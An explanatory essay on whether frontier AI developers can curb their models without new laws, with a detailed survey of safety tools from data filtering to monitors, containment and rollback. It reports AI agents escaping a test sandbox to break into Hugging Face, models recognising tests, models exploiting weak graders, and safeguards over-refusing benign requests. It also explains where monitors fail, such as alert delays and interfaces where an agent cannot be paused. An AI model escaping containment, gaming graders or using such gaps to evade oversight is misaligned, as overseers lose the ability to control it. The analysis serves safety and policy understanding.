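# Can frontier AI developers curb their own systems, and do they need new laws to make them?

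## The claim that developers can already control their own systems

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Others include Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies largely decide for themselves how to test a model, what to stop it from doing and when to release it. This is self-governance, in which a company or an industry sets its own rules and can change or drop them without legal penalty. Under binding regulation, a statute or a public authority imposes duties, with penalties for breaking them.

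*黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* (鲍, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains that the United States has no single federal AI law like Europe's and that Congress has worked on narrower bills instead. Pressure for broader legislation grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace and government rules requiring independent audits. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately endorsed it.

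The reply, which came within two days, was that developers can already adjust their systems (change how they behave) and curb them (limit what they can do, who may use them and for what, or switch them off entirely). On this view, developers need no new law to make them do this.

### The case against new law

Jensen Huang has given the fullest version of that reply. He runs Nvidia, whose chips train and run the largest models, and he made the case at three appearances between 14 and 23 September. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he described pausing and pacing as "voluntary things that they could do" if developers feel their company is out of control, according to a transcript quoted in a Reuters story that Arab News carried. A day later, in the same keynote as Amodei at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference, he said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need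 new regulations," as quoted in The Next Web's *We don’t need any new laws* (2026).

Huang told the Dreamforce audience that safety is an engineering problem and not a legal one, because AI, though complicated, is still a computing system. Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026) reports that he also rejected an OpenAI safety researcher's description of AI as an "alien mind". In his view, AI is hardware and software that people built, so people can control it and existing laws can govern it.

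Huang also argues that a company won't release a product if it isn't confident that the product works and is safe, and will take its time until it has something customers will value. Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* quotes him as saying, "The market forces are already there." He doesn't accept that a company must choose between speed and safety. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reports that he advised businesses to move as fast as they can, and to pause and reassess if they sense that they are losing control of development.

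The journalist Ezra Klein pressed Huang on this in a *New York Times* podcast. Huang answered that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed failures of containment, meaning that the testers had not isolated their agents properly, and of alignment, which he described as telling software which routes to its objective are off limits. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he also backed outside safety auditors and predicted that the computing power spent on evaluation could grow tenfold. He had compared independent testing to a financial audit at the All-In Summit, according to Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*. Huang accepts, then, that the laboratories have problems, but he holds that they can fix them with known methods and that courts and prosecutors can deal with companies that do not. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he told Klein,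 as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026).

President Donald Trump agrees about the law but puts more weight on the government's existing powers. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The same day, in a call that Huang put on speakerphone at the All-In Summit, he called the alarm a hoax but allowed that "we have to do things, and we have to do them prudently" (Business Standard, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). Two weeks later, after lunch with the heads of the main AI companies and the signing of a voluntary accord, he praised their "tremendous self-policing". He said the executives "understand that they have to self-police" and that the country already has regulation through the Justice Department and the FBI (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*, Associated Press).

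Trump also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, but he didn't say what they were. Reuters reports that the defense secretary had blocked Anthropic from certain military contracts because the company refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If he meant that dispute, it is an odd example, because the government was penalising a developer for restricting its own system. Anthropic sued, and in August a judge sided with it in one of the resulting cases.

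Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them. His distrust gives a reason to be suspicious of the request, but it isn't evidence of whether the companies can control their models, which Huang's argument depends on.

Two other chief executives hold views similar to Huang's. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expects competition to reward caution. In remarks reported by Business Today, he said that any laboratory that neglects alignment "will fall behind". Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who interviewed both Huang and Amodei at Dreamforce, said afterwards that the laboratories can set their own pace and must take responsibility for the results.

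### What developers say about their own tools

The people who build the models are less sure that they can control them. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a short OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they write that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable". They warn that even if OpenAI managed to build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

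Of these two admissions, the one about monitoring is more useful as evidence. It describes models that OpenAI has already built, and a developer relies on monitoring to know when it needs any of its other tools. The sentence about superintelligence is a conjecture about systems that do not exist yet, and Huang could fairly group it with the predictions he calls unscientific. Altman made a similar distinction on X that day. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, he expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the immediate term, and leaves the question of how much smarter than people AI should become for "soon".

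OpenAI has said something similar for years. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called the technical capability to make a superintelligence safe "an open research question" and proposed an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits. But it also judged the risks of the models of that time to be in line with those of other internet technologies. By 2026, the difficulty of making systems safe had moved from future systems to present ones.

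The November 2026 essay also supports Huang's view in one respect. Altman and Brockman say that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". No statute required the pause. But they also complain that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A week earlier the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked for shared measures of progress and of the ability to monitor models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If OpenAI cannot tell what its rivals do, the public probably cannot either.

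Altman and Brockman ask for shared standards but not for a statute. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, was blunter, saying in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column that quotes him, presents that week's statements as a plea from the industry to be stopped. This is a fair description of Suleyman and of Amodei, who wants the government to have authority to block training or releases, but it fits Altman and Brockman's essay only loosely. OpenAI has, however, pushed for tighter rules on other occasions.

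Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had also complained in October, at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, that the toys he buys for his children face more regulation than the superintelligence he works on. He compared the industry to Formula One at night, "without maybe brakes in the cars" and with nobody willing to put up a guardrail, according to an AFP report in The Standard. The comparison combines two different problems. Missing brakes would mean that developers lack the tools to control their own systems. The guardrail stands for public regulation, which may still be needed even if developers have those tools.

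More than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Dina, the signatories say each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. When Klein put this to Huang, Huang rejected the premise and said nobody is pushing the laboratories to ship untested products. The signatories' claim is about incentives, because a company may be able to stop and still have strong reasons not to.

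A report by Madison Mills of Axios, published on 24 November, raises doubts about the tools themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones entirely. The summary doesn't give a figure for "many", and staff beliefs are weaker evidence than a test result. Amodei confirmed part of the reporting and said that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed work on its next model. This might partly support Huang's position, since he recommends holding back a model that nobody trusts. But holding a model back is enough only if it can do no harm from inside the laboratory, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

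### The commercial interests on each side

Nvidia sells the chips used in the AI race. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* calls it the top beneficiary of the AI infrastructure build-out and reports that its shares fell 3.4% on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, as investors worried about slower spending. Nvidia also produces open models and agents, so some new rules could apply to it directly. Trump has campaigned for data-centre construction, which he calls the oil of the next 20 to 25 years.

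The developers who ask for rules also have interests. Huang suggested in July that some companies invoke safety to obtain regulations that favour them, Axios reported in *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The charge seems plausible, because a large company can absorb the fixed cost of audits more easily than a new rival can. Plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI similarly say that the companies' agreement to slow development is self-serving and meant to limit competition. In 2023 OpenAI proposed that governments exempt smaller models from licences and audits. This only partly answers the charge, because the exemption would spare most start-ups but not a newcomer trying to reach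 the frontier.

Both sides would gain from getting their way, so their motives do little to settle who is right. Motive is perhaps a slight reason to believe the admissions about monitoring, since a company does not usually volunteer that its product is getting harder to supervise when customers and plaintiffs' lawyers will read it. But a warning that a product is almost too powerful to control is also good advertising.

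### Four conditions

Nobody in this debate disputes that OpenAI can decline to release a model. Huang's conclusion, that new law is unnecessary, takes a good deal more than that. Four things have to be true together:

1. The tools exist: developers have technical means to adjust, restrict or stop their systems.
2. The tools work: they do what developers expect of them, on current models and under realistic pressure.
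3. Developers use the tools when it is costly to do so, for instance when a rival is about to release something better.
4. Outsiders can check that all this is so.

A company could behave well unobserved, but Huang's own enforcement mechanisms depend on the last item. Customers can punish an unsafe product only if they can recognise one, and a prosecutor can apply existing law only to conduct that comes to light. Huang seems to accept this, since he supports outside auditors. However, the comparison with financial auditing fits poorly with the rest of his case, because the law requires listed American companies to have their accounts audited.

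Huang's remarks also bear on how developers use the tools. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most AI laboratories put 80% into capability. He expects that balance to flip. If his figures are roughly right, the market forces he relies on have so far led most laboratories to spend most of their effort on making models stronger. The balance may change as the companies mature, but that is a forecast, and Huang elsewhere asks people not to base policy on forecasts.

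Infobae cites several cases that cast doubt on Huang's faith in the market. A faulty product from the security company CrowdStrike grounded thousands of flights in 2024. Meta recently paid 18 billion dollars to settle a suit over harm to minors on its social networks. OpenAI faces suits connected with the suicides of young people who had held long conversations with its chatbot. All three companies had commercial reasons to avoid these outcomes. Huang can reply that the legal system has made them pay, or may yet do so, and that this is how liability is supposed to work. But payment after the fact may not be enough if the harm is very large, and Huang himself speaks of damage to humanity that would be "too great".

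### Control it or shut down

That phrase comes from the strongest passage of the Klein interview, where Huang argues that either a laboratory can contain its experiments and should do so, or it cannot, and then "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". On this argument, Congress has nothing to do in either case. The argument has force against a developer who warns of catastrophe and then starts a training run, because if the warning is accurate, the developer has to explain why it is still open.

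It is less clear who would shut the company down. If the company closed itself, it would be taking the most expensive step open to any business because of its own doubts, while its competitors carried on. This branch of the argument therefore assumes that developers will use their tools even when doing so hurts their business, which the staff letter denies. Huang supports the assumption by arguing that developers are able to choose. "These are companies with agency," he says, and he cannot believe that some 400 million Americans are pushing them to launch untested products. But the letter's signatories wrote about pressure from competitors, not from the public, and AFP's report from Bangkok likewise describes a hyper-competitive race for investment. An executive can be free to stop and still expect to lose investors, staff and customers by stopping first.

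If the government is to close the laboratory instead, some official needs the legal power to do so before the damage happens. The civil and criminal liability that Huang cites mostly applies afterwards. It might still deter developers if their executives fear it enough, but that again assumes developers will be cautious when caution is expensive. OpenAI's September pause is evidence for that assumption, but it does not show that the company's rivals would do the same.

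The dilemma also leaves out a laboratory that wrongly believes it has control. All of Huang's advice relies on the company's own confidence to decide whether to release or pause. OpenAI presumably did not expect its agents to leave the test environment in July. If models become harder to monitor as they improve, a developer's confidence will become less reliable as mistakes become more serious. At the All-In Summit, Huang argued that work on self-improving AI inside a laboratory is separate from the release of products, where strict controls apply. But a break-in that began during testing suggests that those controls have to start before release.

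None of this shows that a new law would do better, and the remedy depends on which of the four conditions fails. If good tools go unused because they are expensive, a law can help by imposing the same expense on every competitor. If developers use the tools but outsiders cannot tell, requiring developers to admit auditors and publish results might be enough, and Huang already approves of the auditors. If the tools do not work, a law requiring companies to have them will also fail.

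One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill. As 鲍 describes it, the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to limit, pause or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system shows signs of a catastrophic loss of control. This addresses the problem of an unwilling company, because the department could order it to act. The bill would not help if the shutdown mechanism failed, and would help little if the signs went unnoticed, because the department would probably depend on the same monitoring that Altman and Brockman say is getting harder. A failed safeguard therefore weakens the case for this kind of law about as much as the case for self-governance. People who think the tools do not work have to argue for something stricter, such as the halt on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders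 and others want until federal rules for safety review are in place.

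## The tools developers have and how each works

Huang's argument depends on developers having tools to curb their systems, and he is right about that much. Developers have about a dozen such tools, which differ considerably in what they act on and what they need to work.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers first pre-train it, adjusting the weights until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text. They then train it to act as an assistant, mostly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Some safety tools change the weights, while others are software, staff and rules around the finished model.

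OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both in detail. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Astra is OpenAI's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Before and during training

The first tool is filtering, in which a developer runs software over the collected text before pre-training to remove what the model should not learn, such as working instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The filter can only remove text it recognises, and it will also remove some useful science, because people who design vaccines read many of the same papers. Filtering is the slowest tool to apply, because a developer that discovers a gap can't delete a document from a finished model and has to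 wait for the next pre-training run to correct it fully. But the effect tends to last, since anyone who wants the model to have the missing knowledge has to teach it.

Developers choose training data partly to influence how a model behaves, as well as what it knows. OpenAI says that it filters Astra's training data, partly to reduce personal information, and attributes some of the model's better behaviour to changes in the mix of pre-training text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is improving its pre-training data and RL tasks to make its next model better aligned.

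The main tool for shaping behaviour is training on preferences. Originally, people compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict which they would prefer, and reinforcement learning pushed the main model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. In 2022 Anthropic proposed replacing many of the human comparisons with a model's own judgments, based on a written list of principles. OpenAI and Anthropic now both write out their principles at length. OpenAI trains its models on worked examples of how its Model Spec applies, and Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 5 system card how closely that model follows Claude's constitution.

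All of this depends on how well the score captures what researchers want. If it fails to, a model can do well in training without behaving as they want, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company is trying to close that gap by improving its reward models, training models to be more honest about their own actions, and discouraging behaviour that exploits weak graders or weak oversight.

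Refusal training uses the same methods for a narrower purpose. The developer writes a policy, collects requests that the model should refuse and similar ones that it should answer, adds disguised versions of the harmful ones, and trains the model on all of them. For Astra, OpenAI also built practice environments from real cybersecurity traffic to teach the model to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers. It also trained the model on a second, stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts that look risky without the further round of training that a change usually requires.

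Safeguards also block some legitimate work. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models on biology, found that Astra with its safeguards on allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused more of the harmful requests, but it also refused nearly five times as many benign ones.

Developers can adjust behaviour much more quickly by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of every conversation. When Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on its website, and put off correcting it through training until later models. An edit like this takes effect at once and the developer can reverse it just as fast, but it only reaches people who use the model through that website.

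A developer can also try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. The developer assembles examples of the unwanted material and of related material worth keeping, then trains the model until it performs badly on the first set and as well as before on the second. This takes much less compute than a new pre-training run. However, it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or has only stopped producing it, in which case a little further training can bring the knowledge back. OpenAI describes its defence of Astra as refusals, monitors, and detection after the fact, so unlearning seems to play a small part in it.

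### Before release

Evaluations restrict nothing by themselves. They tell the developer which restrictions a model needs, or whether to release it at all.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. OpenAI, for example, believes a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is the main thing stopping a novice from making a known biological weapon. It therefore builds tests of that skill, gives some of them to human experts, and uses a high expert score as the threshold. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology and applies the safeguards for that level.

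Refusals make test scores harder to interpret. On a sixty-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Without this correction, a developer could mistake a model's refusals for a lack of ability. Even corrected scores may understate what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might improve its performance.

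Red-teaming tests the safeguards by having people or other models attack them. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how testers use misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. It also reports Anthropic's warning in November that single-prompt tests may miss what happens as a conversation develops. Red-teaming can take a lot of computing. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time, or almost 23 years on a single chip, excluding the computing for the attacking models.

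Alignment evaluations measure what a model tends to do, including when nobody has asked for anything harmful. OpenAI plants tempting shortcuts in difficult tasks and counts how often the model takes them. It also replays past tasks with new models. For Astra, it took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra write that turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated each result for severity. Replaying tasks this way gives a developer some idea of how a model will behave in real work before anyone relies on it.

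These tests assume that a model behaves the same under evaluation as it does elsewhere, which is doubtful if the model can tell the difference. Anthropic concedes that Claude Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use even when it doesn't mention this in its reasoning, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

Interpretability partly addresses this problem. Researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, instead of what the model writes. In the simplest version, they run the model on examples with and without some property, such as deception, and train a small detector to tell the two sets of activations apart. They can also suppress an internal pattern associated with being tested and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The detectors take little compute to run, but activation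 patterns differ between models, so OpenAI retrains and retunes its detectors for each one. The work also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a finished product can't do it.

One way to turn these results into a decision is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. A safety case starts with one claim, such as that a release will not cause severe harm, and splits it into smaller claims that together would make it true. It then gives the evidence for each smaller claim and whatever would count against it. A reviewer who did not build the system then looks for the weakest part of the argument.

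In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Four other claims support this second one, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and the alignment tests. Anthropic judges that if the second claim were false, the resulting catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The argument therefore relies mostly on the models being aligned, and much less on catching one that isn't. Anthropic also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, and this would weaken the alignment tests that partly support the second claim.

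Developers can follow the same procedure before an RL run, because a model can do damage during training, long before anyone considers releasing it. During RL, the model may repeatedly execute code and use tools, with rewards for whatever succeeds. A case for a training run would state which tools and networks the model can reach, what it could do with them at its expected ability, which barriers and monitors are in place, and how smaller versions behaved. If monitoring during the run contradicts one of these claims, the approval no longer holds and the developer has to reopen the case.

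OpenAI applied much of this reasoning in the summer of 2026, when it held back its largest planned RL run and used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The main drawbacks of a safety case are delay and the senior staff time it takes. It can't restrain a developer unless its reviewers have the power to reject it.

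### While the model is in use

Once customers have access, the developer can screen every exchange. The fastest screen on Astra is a set of activation classifiers, small detectors of the kind interpretability researchers build, which run while the model generates text. If the pattern of activations inside the model resembles the start of something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI reserves this arrangement for higher-risk uses.

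OpenAI runs all conversations through a two-stage misuse monitor. A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation involves relevant topics in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained on OpenAI's safety policy classifies the response by threat category, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. This saves money because the slower model is more expensive to run and only processes the small share of traffic that the classifier passes on.

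A developer can retrain a classifier or move its threshold without touching the main model, so classifiers are among the quickest tools to tighten and the easiest to loosen. Here too, ordinary users bear the burden of stricter settings, and a classifier that interrupted two tasks in five would be hard to sell. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, its classifiers triggered on 5% of a benchmark called FrontierBench, down from 42%, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, which calls this a great trade if one can live with slightly weaker protection.

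Misuse classifiers look for harmful requests and answers. Astra has a separate monitor for misalignment, which here means the model doing things its user did not ask for. The monitor reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before and between actions. It looks for problems such as unauthorised access to sensitive data or destructive changes the user did not request. If it finds a serious case, it can pause or end the conversation, and in some products the user can review the explanation and decide whether to resume.

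The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance. This keeps the agent fast, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. What the monitor can do also varies by product. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can connect through several interfaces, some of which don't link each request to the previous one. On those interfaces, the monitor can still send an alert, but it cannot reconstruct the whole sequence of actions or pause it automatically.

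OpenAI uses a deeper version internally. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation), followed by a human response. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The two periods can add up to an hour, which is a very long time for an agent that is breaking into a network. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

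Monitors that read a model's reasoning have less evidence to work with when the model acts without writing much down or can control what it writes. OpenAI reports that Astra is worse than its predecessor in both respects. Actions are harder to hide, so OpenAI's production monitor reads both reasoning and actions. The company is also studying activation-based methods as an alternative.

Access tiers let developers give some users capabilities that they withhold from others. Some knowledge is useful to attackers and defenders alike, and a content filter cannot distinguish between two people who type the same sentence. OpenAI therefore verifies identities through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, also known as Daybreak, and gives verified security workers a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue, with monitoring still on. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that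 a flaw is real. Astra completes 2.4% of tasks that ask for one in its standard configuration and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A parallel programme covers biology research.

Those figures also show how much the standard safeguards limit defenders who have not enrolled. Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. thezvi writes that Hugging Face, as he understands the reports, had not joined it and was trying to respond to the July break-in with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. If so, safeguards meant to stop attackers hindered a victim's response. Developers can grant or revoke access within moments, but verifying applicants takes staff time, and the scheme depends on reliable identity checks and the security of each account. OpenAI requires members to add extra security to their accounts before using Daybreak Blue.

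Unlike the other tools, containment does not depend on anyone detecting bad intent. A sandbox (a closed computing environment) restricts which files and programs a model can access, and network controls limit what it can reach outside. OpenAI now isolates any workload that runs code written by a model, and aims to arrange its network so that one breach does not give access to the internet or to other internal systems.

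Developers can cut a connection quickly, but building good isolation takes much longer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restored a limited and safer way to run code fairly quickly. It then went through its research workloads one by one, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. The company reports great cost and delay to its research. Containment also makes a model less useful, since many tasks need the internet. It also depends on software with no exploitable holes, which is hard to achieve when the model is exceptionally good at finding them. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

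### One dangerous request, layer by layer

Suppose someone with an ordinary account opens Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asks Astra to find unknown flaws in a power station's control software and build a working attack.

The first safeguards depend on the account. This user has no trusted access, so the standard restrictions apply, and if earlier activity has marked the account as high-risk, Astra works under its stricter refusal boundary. The request then reaches the model, which is trained to refuse this kind of request, so the attempt most likely ends there.

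If the model starts to comply, the activation classifiers may stop the output mid-sentence while the separate check runs. The topic classifier should recognise the subject as cybersecurity and pass the exchange to the slower safety model. OpenAI tells that model to block, among other things, building chained exploits for someone outside the access programme. If the agent gets as far as running commands, its sandbox limits them. A second model, Auto-review, examines certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and can refuse them.

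The misalignment monitor may contribute little, because it looks for actions that the user did not want, and this user wants the attack. Conversely, when an agent attacks a third party on its own initiative, there is no malicious prompt for a misuse screen to catch. A count of Astra's layers should therefore include only those that apply to the threat in question.

If an account makes repeated attempts, OpenAI can submit it to deeper automated review and sometimes human review, then restrict or ban it. OpenAI now monitors high-risk users across conversations, because a harmful project may consist of steps that each look permissible. If a request comes through another company's product, that company can attach an identifier to each user so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

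The stack gives more protection when its layers fail separately. If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, one in a thousand gets through when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten gets through when all three miss the same requests. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make their errors less alike. But one company writes the policy behind all the layers, so a request that the policy overlooks will probably pass every one.

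The power station's own security team might send the same request, and they would get the same treatment until OpenAI had verified them. Even in the Daybreak Blue configuration, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of the tasks in OpenAI's broadest test of advanced cyber requests, because the configuration covers defensive work and not every kind of attack.

### Last resorts

When the layers fail, a developer can put an earlier version of the model back into service. A rollback is fast if the company has kept the old version and the hardware to run it, and the company can reverse it after fixing the new version. But the older model may have the same fault, because many defects come from data or training methods that successive models share. A fault that testers missed in the new version could easily be in the old one too. Rollback also cannot recall an answer that a user has copied or undo an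 action that an agent has taken.

Withdrawing a model altogether avoids the shared-fault problem, but it is more disruptive because customers have built products on the model and may have agents in the middle of long jobs. Withdrawal is technically simple for a company that runs the model on its own servers. The decision is harder because the evidence is usually incomplete when the company has to make it.

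Developers can easily resume training after a halt because they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run and can continue from the last one. A halt does leave chips idle and lose time. Anthropic's latest postponement of pre-training is for at least six weeks, which its chief executive calls substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

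Halting training does not stop a model that is already running. After the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test, OpenAI had to suspend the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. To do this, a company needs to know what is running, where, and with which permissions. On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page calls "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". If OpenAI was still building such a system in November, its ability to stop everything at once in July was presumably less complete than the phrase "switch it off" suggests.

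### When the weights leave the company

Classifiers, monitors, access tiers, account bans and rollback all run on the developer's own servers. If a company publishes a model's weights, people can download the model and run it on their own machines without any of these controls. Withdrawing the model then has little effect, because the developer can remove the file from its website but not from other people's computers. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to contain it.

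The only safeguards that remain are those that training put into the weights, and some last longer than others. Refusals are relatively weak because the new owner can wear them away by training the model further for other purposes, sometimes without meaning to. Unlearning has a similar weakness if it only suppressed the knowledge. Filtering the pre-training data holds up best. A developer planning to publish weights therefore has to do most of its safety work before pre-training ends, and to evaluate the model as if all its refusals were gone, because it will have no second chance. Open weights do help meet the fourth of Huang's conditions, that outsiders can check, because any researcher can study a published model's internals without asking permission.

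Theft of the weights has the same consequences, but without the preparation. A company that meant to keep its model on its own servers may have left dangerous knowledge in, relying on classifiers to keep users from reaching it. Every tool that runs on those servers therefore depends on the security of the weights. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, limits who can open them, and watches for attempts to copy weights out of its systems. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, partly to prevent theft. Such measures slow research, and a company can tighten them at any time, but they do nothing about a copy that has already been stolen.

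People can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, and the new model gains some of the original's skill but none of its surrounding safeguards. thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation in the models it released in November.

### When the model never leaves

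Keeping a model in-house stops customers from misusing it but leaves most other problems unsolved. Anthropic told Axios that holding a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk, according to Exame.

Several tools were designed for outside users and don't carry over to use inside the company. Identity checks and account bans have little purpose when the user is a colleague with a legitimate reason to push the model hard, or another copy of the model. There is also no release decision, which is the point much of the testing leads up to. The model may not refuse dangerous requests either. For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version next to the fully trained one, because testers can't measure how well a model does dangerous tasks if it refuses them. Researchers need such versions, but these have the greatest potential for misuse and the least built-in protection.

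Written policies have also tended to focus on the models customers use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, applies to models deployed externally, but to those deployed internally only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and the largest RL runs, and did not monitor every evaluation or training run in which a model used tools.

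OpenAI has since closed much of that gap. It requires monitoring for all tool use by Astra models and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal use and external use as separate stages with their own defences. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment. For internal use, it distinguishes monitoring after the fact from interventions that block an action, such as sandboxes, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers.

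A developer has to run a new model inside the company to find out whether it is safe to use there, and no rule can change that. The first evaluation takes place before anyone has evidence about the model, so during that period the developer depends almost entirely on containment and on what it learned from smaller models.

| Tool | What it acts on | Main cost | Main dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
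| Data filtering | Text used in pre-training | Lost useful knowledge; changes wait for the next run | Recognising dangerous text |
| Preference and refusal training | Weights | Legitimate requests refused | Scores that capture what the developer wants |
| Unlearning | Weights of a trained model | Damage to neighbouring knowledge | Real removal, not suppression |
| Capability and alignment evaluations | Decisions about safeguards and release | Computing power, expert time, delay | A model that behaves the same when tested |
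| Interpretability | Activations | Research effort, repeated for each model | Access to internals; reliable detectors |
| Safety case | Approval of a training run or release | Senior staff time, delay | Sound evidence and a reviewer who can refuse |
| Classifiers | Prompts, answers and activations | Interrupted or blocked work | A policy that covers the threat |
| Chain-of-thought and action monitoring | Reasoning and actions of agents | About 20% of monitored computing power at OpenAI | Legible reasoning; a response in time |
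| Tiered access | Who can use which abilities | Verification; unenrolled defenders lose out | Sound identity checks and secure accounts |
| Containment | Files, programs and networks in reach | Slower research, less useful agents | Software without exploitable holes |
| Weight security | Stored copies of the model | Slower research | Keeping out thieves and insiders |
| Rollback and withdrawal | The version in service | Disrupted customers | Control of every copy; a sound earlier version for rollback |
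| Halt to training | Runs in progress | Idle chips, lost time against rivals | Knowing what is running, and a decision to stop |

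## What controlled tests show about the tools

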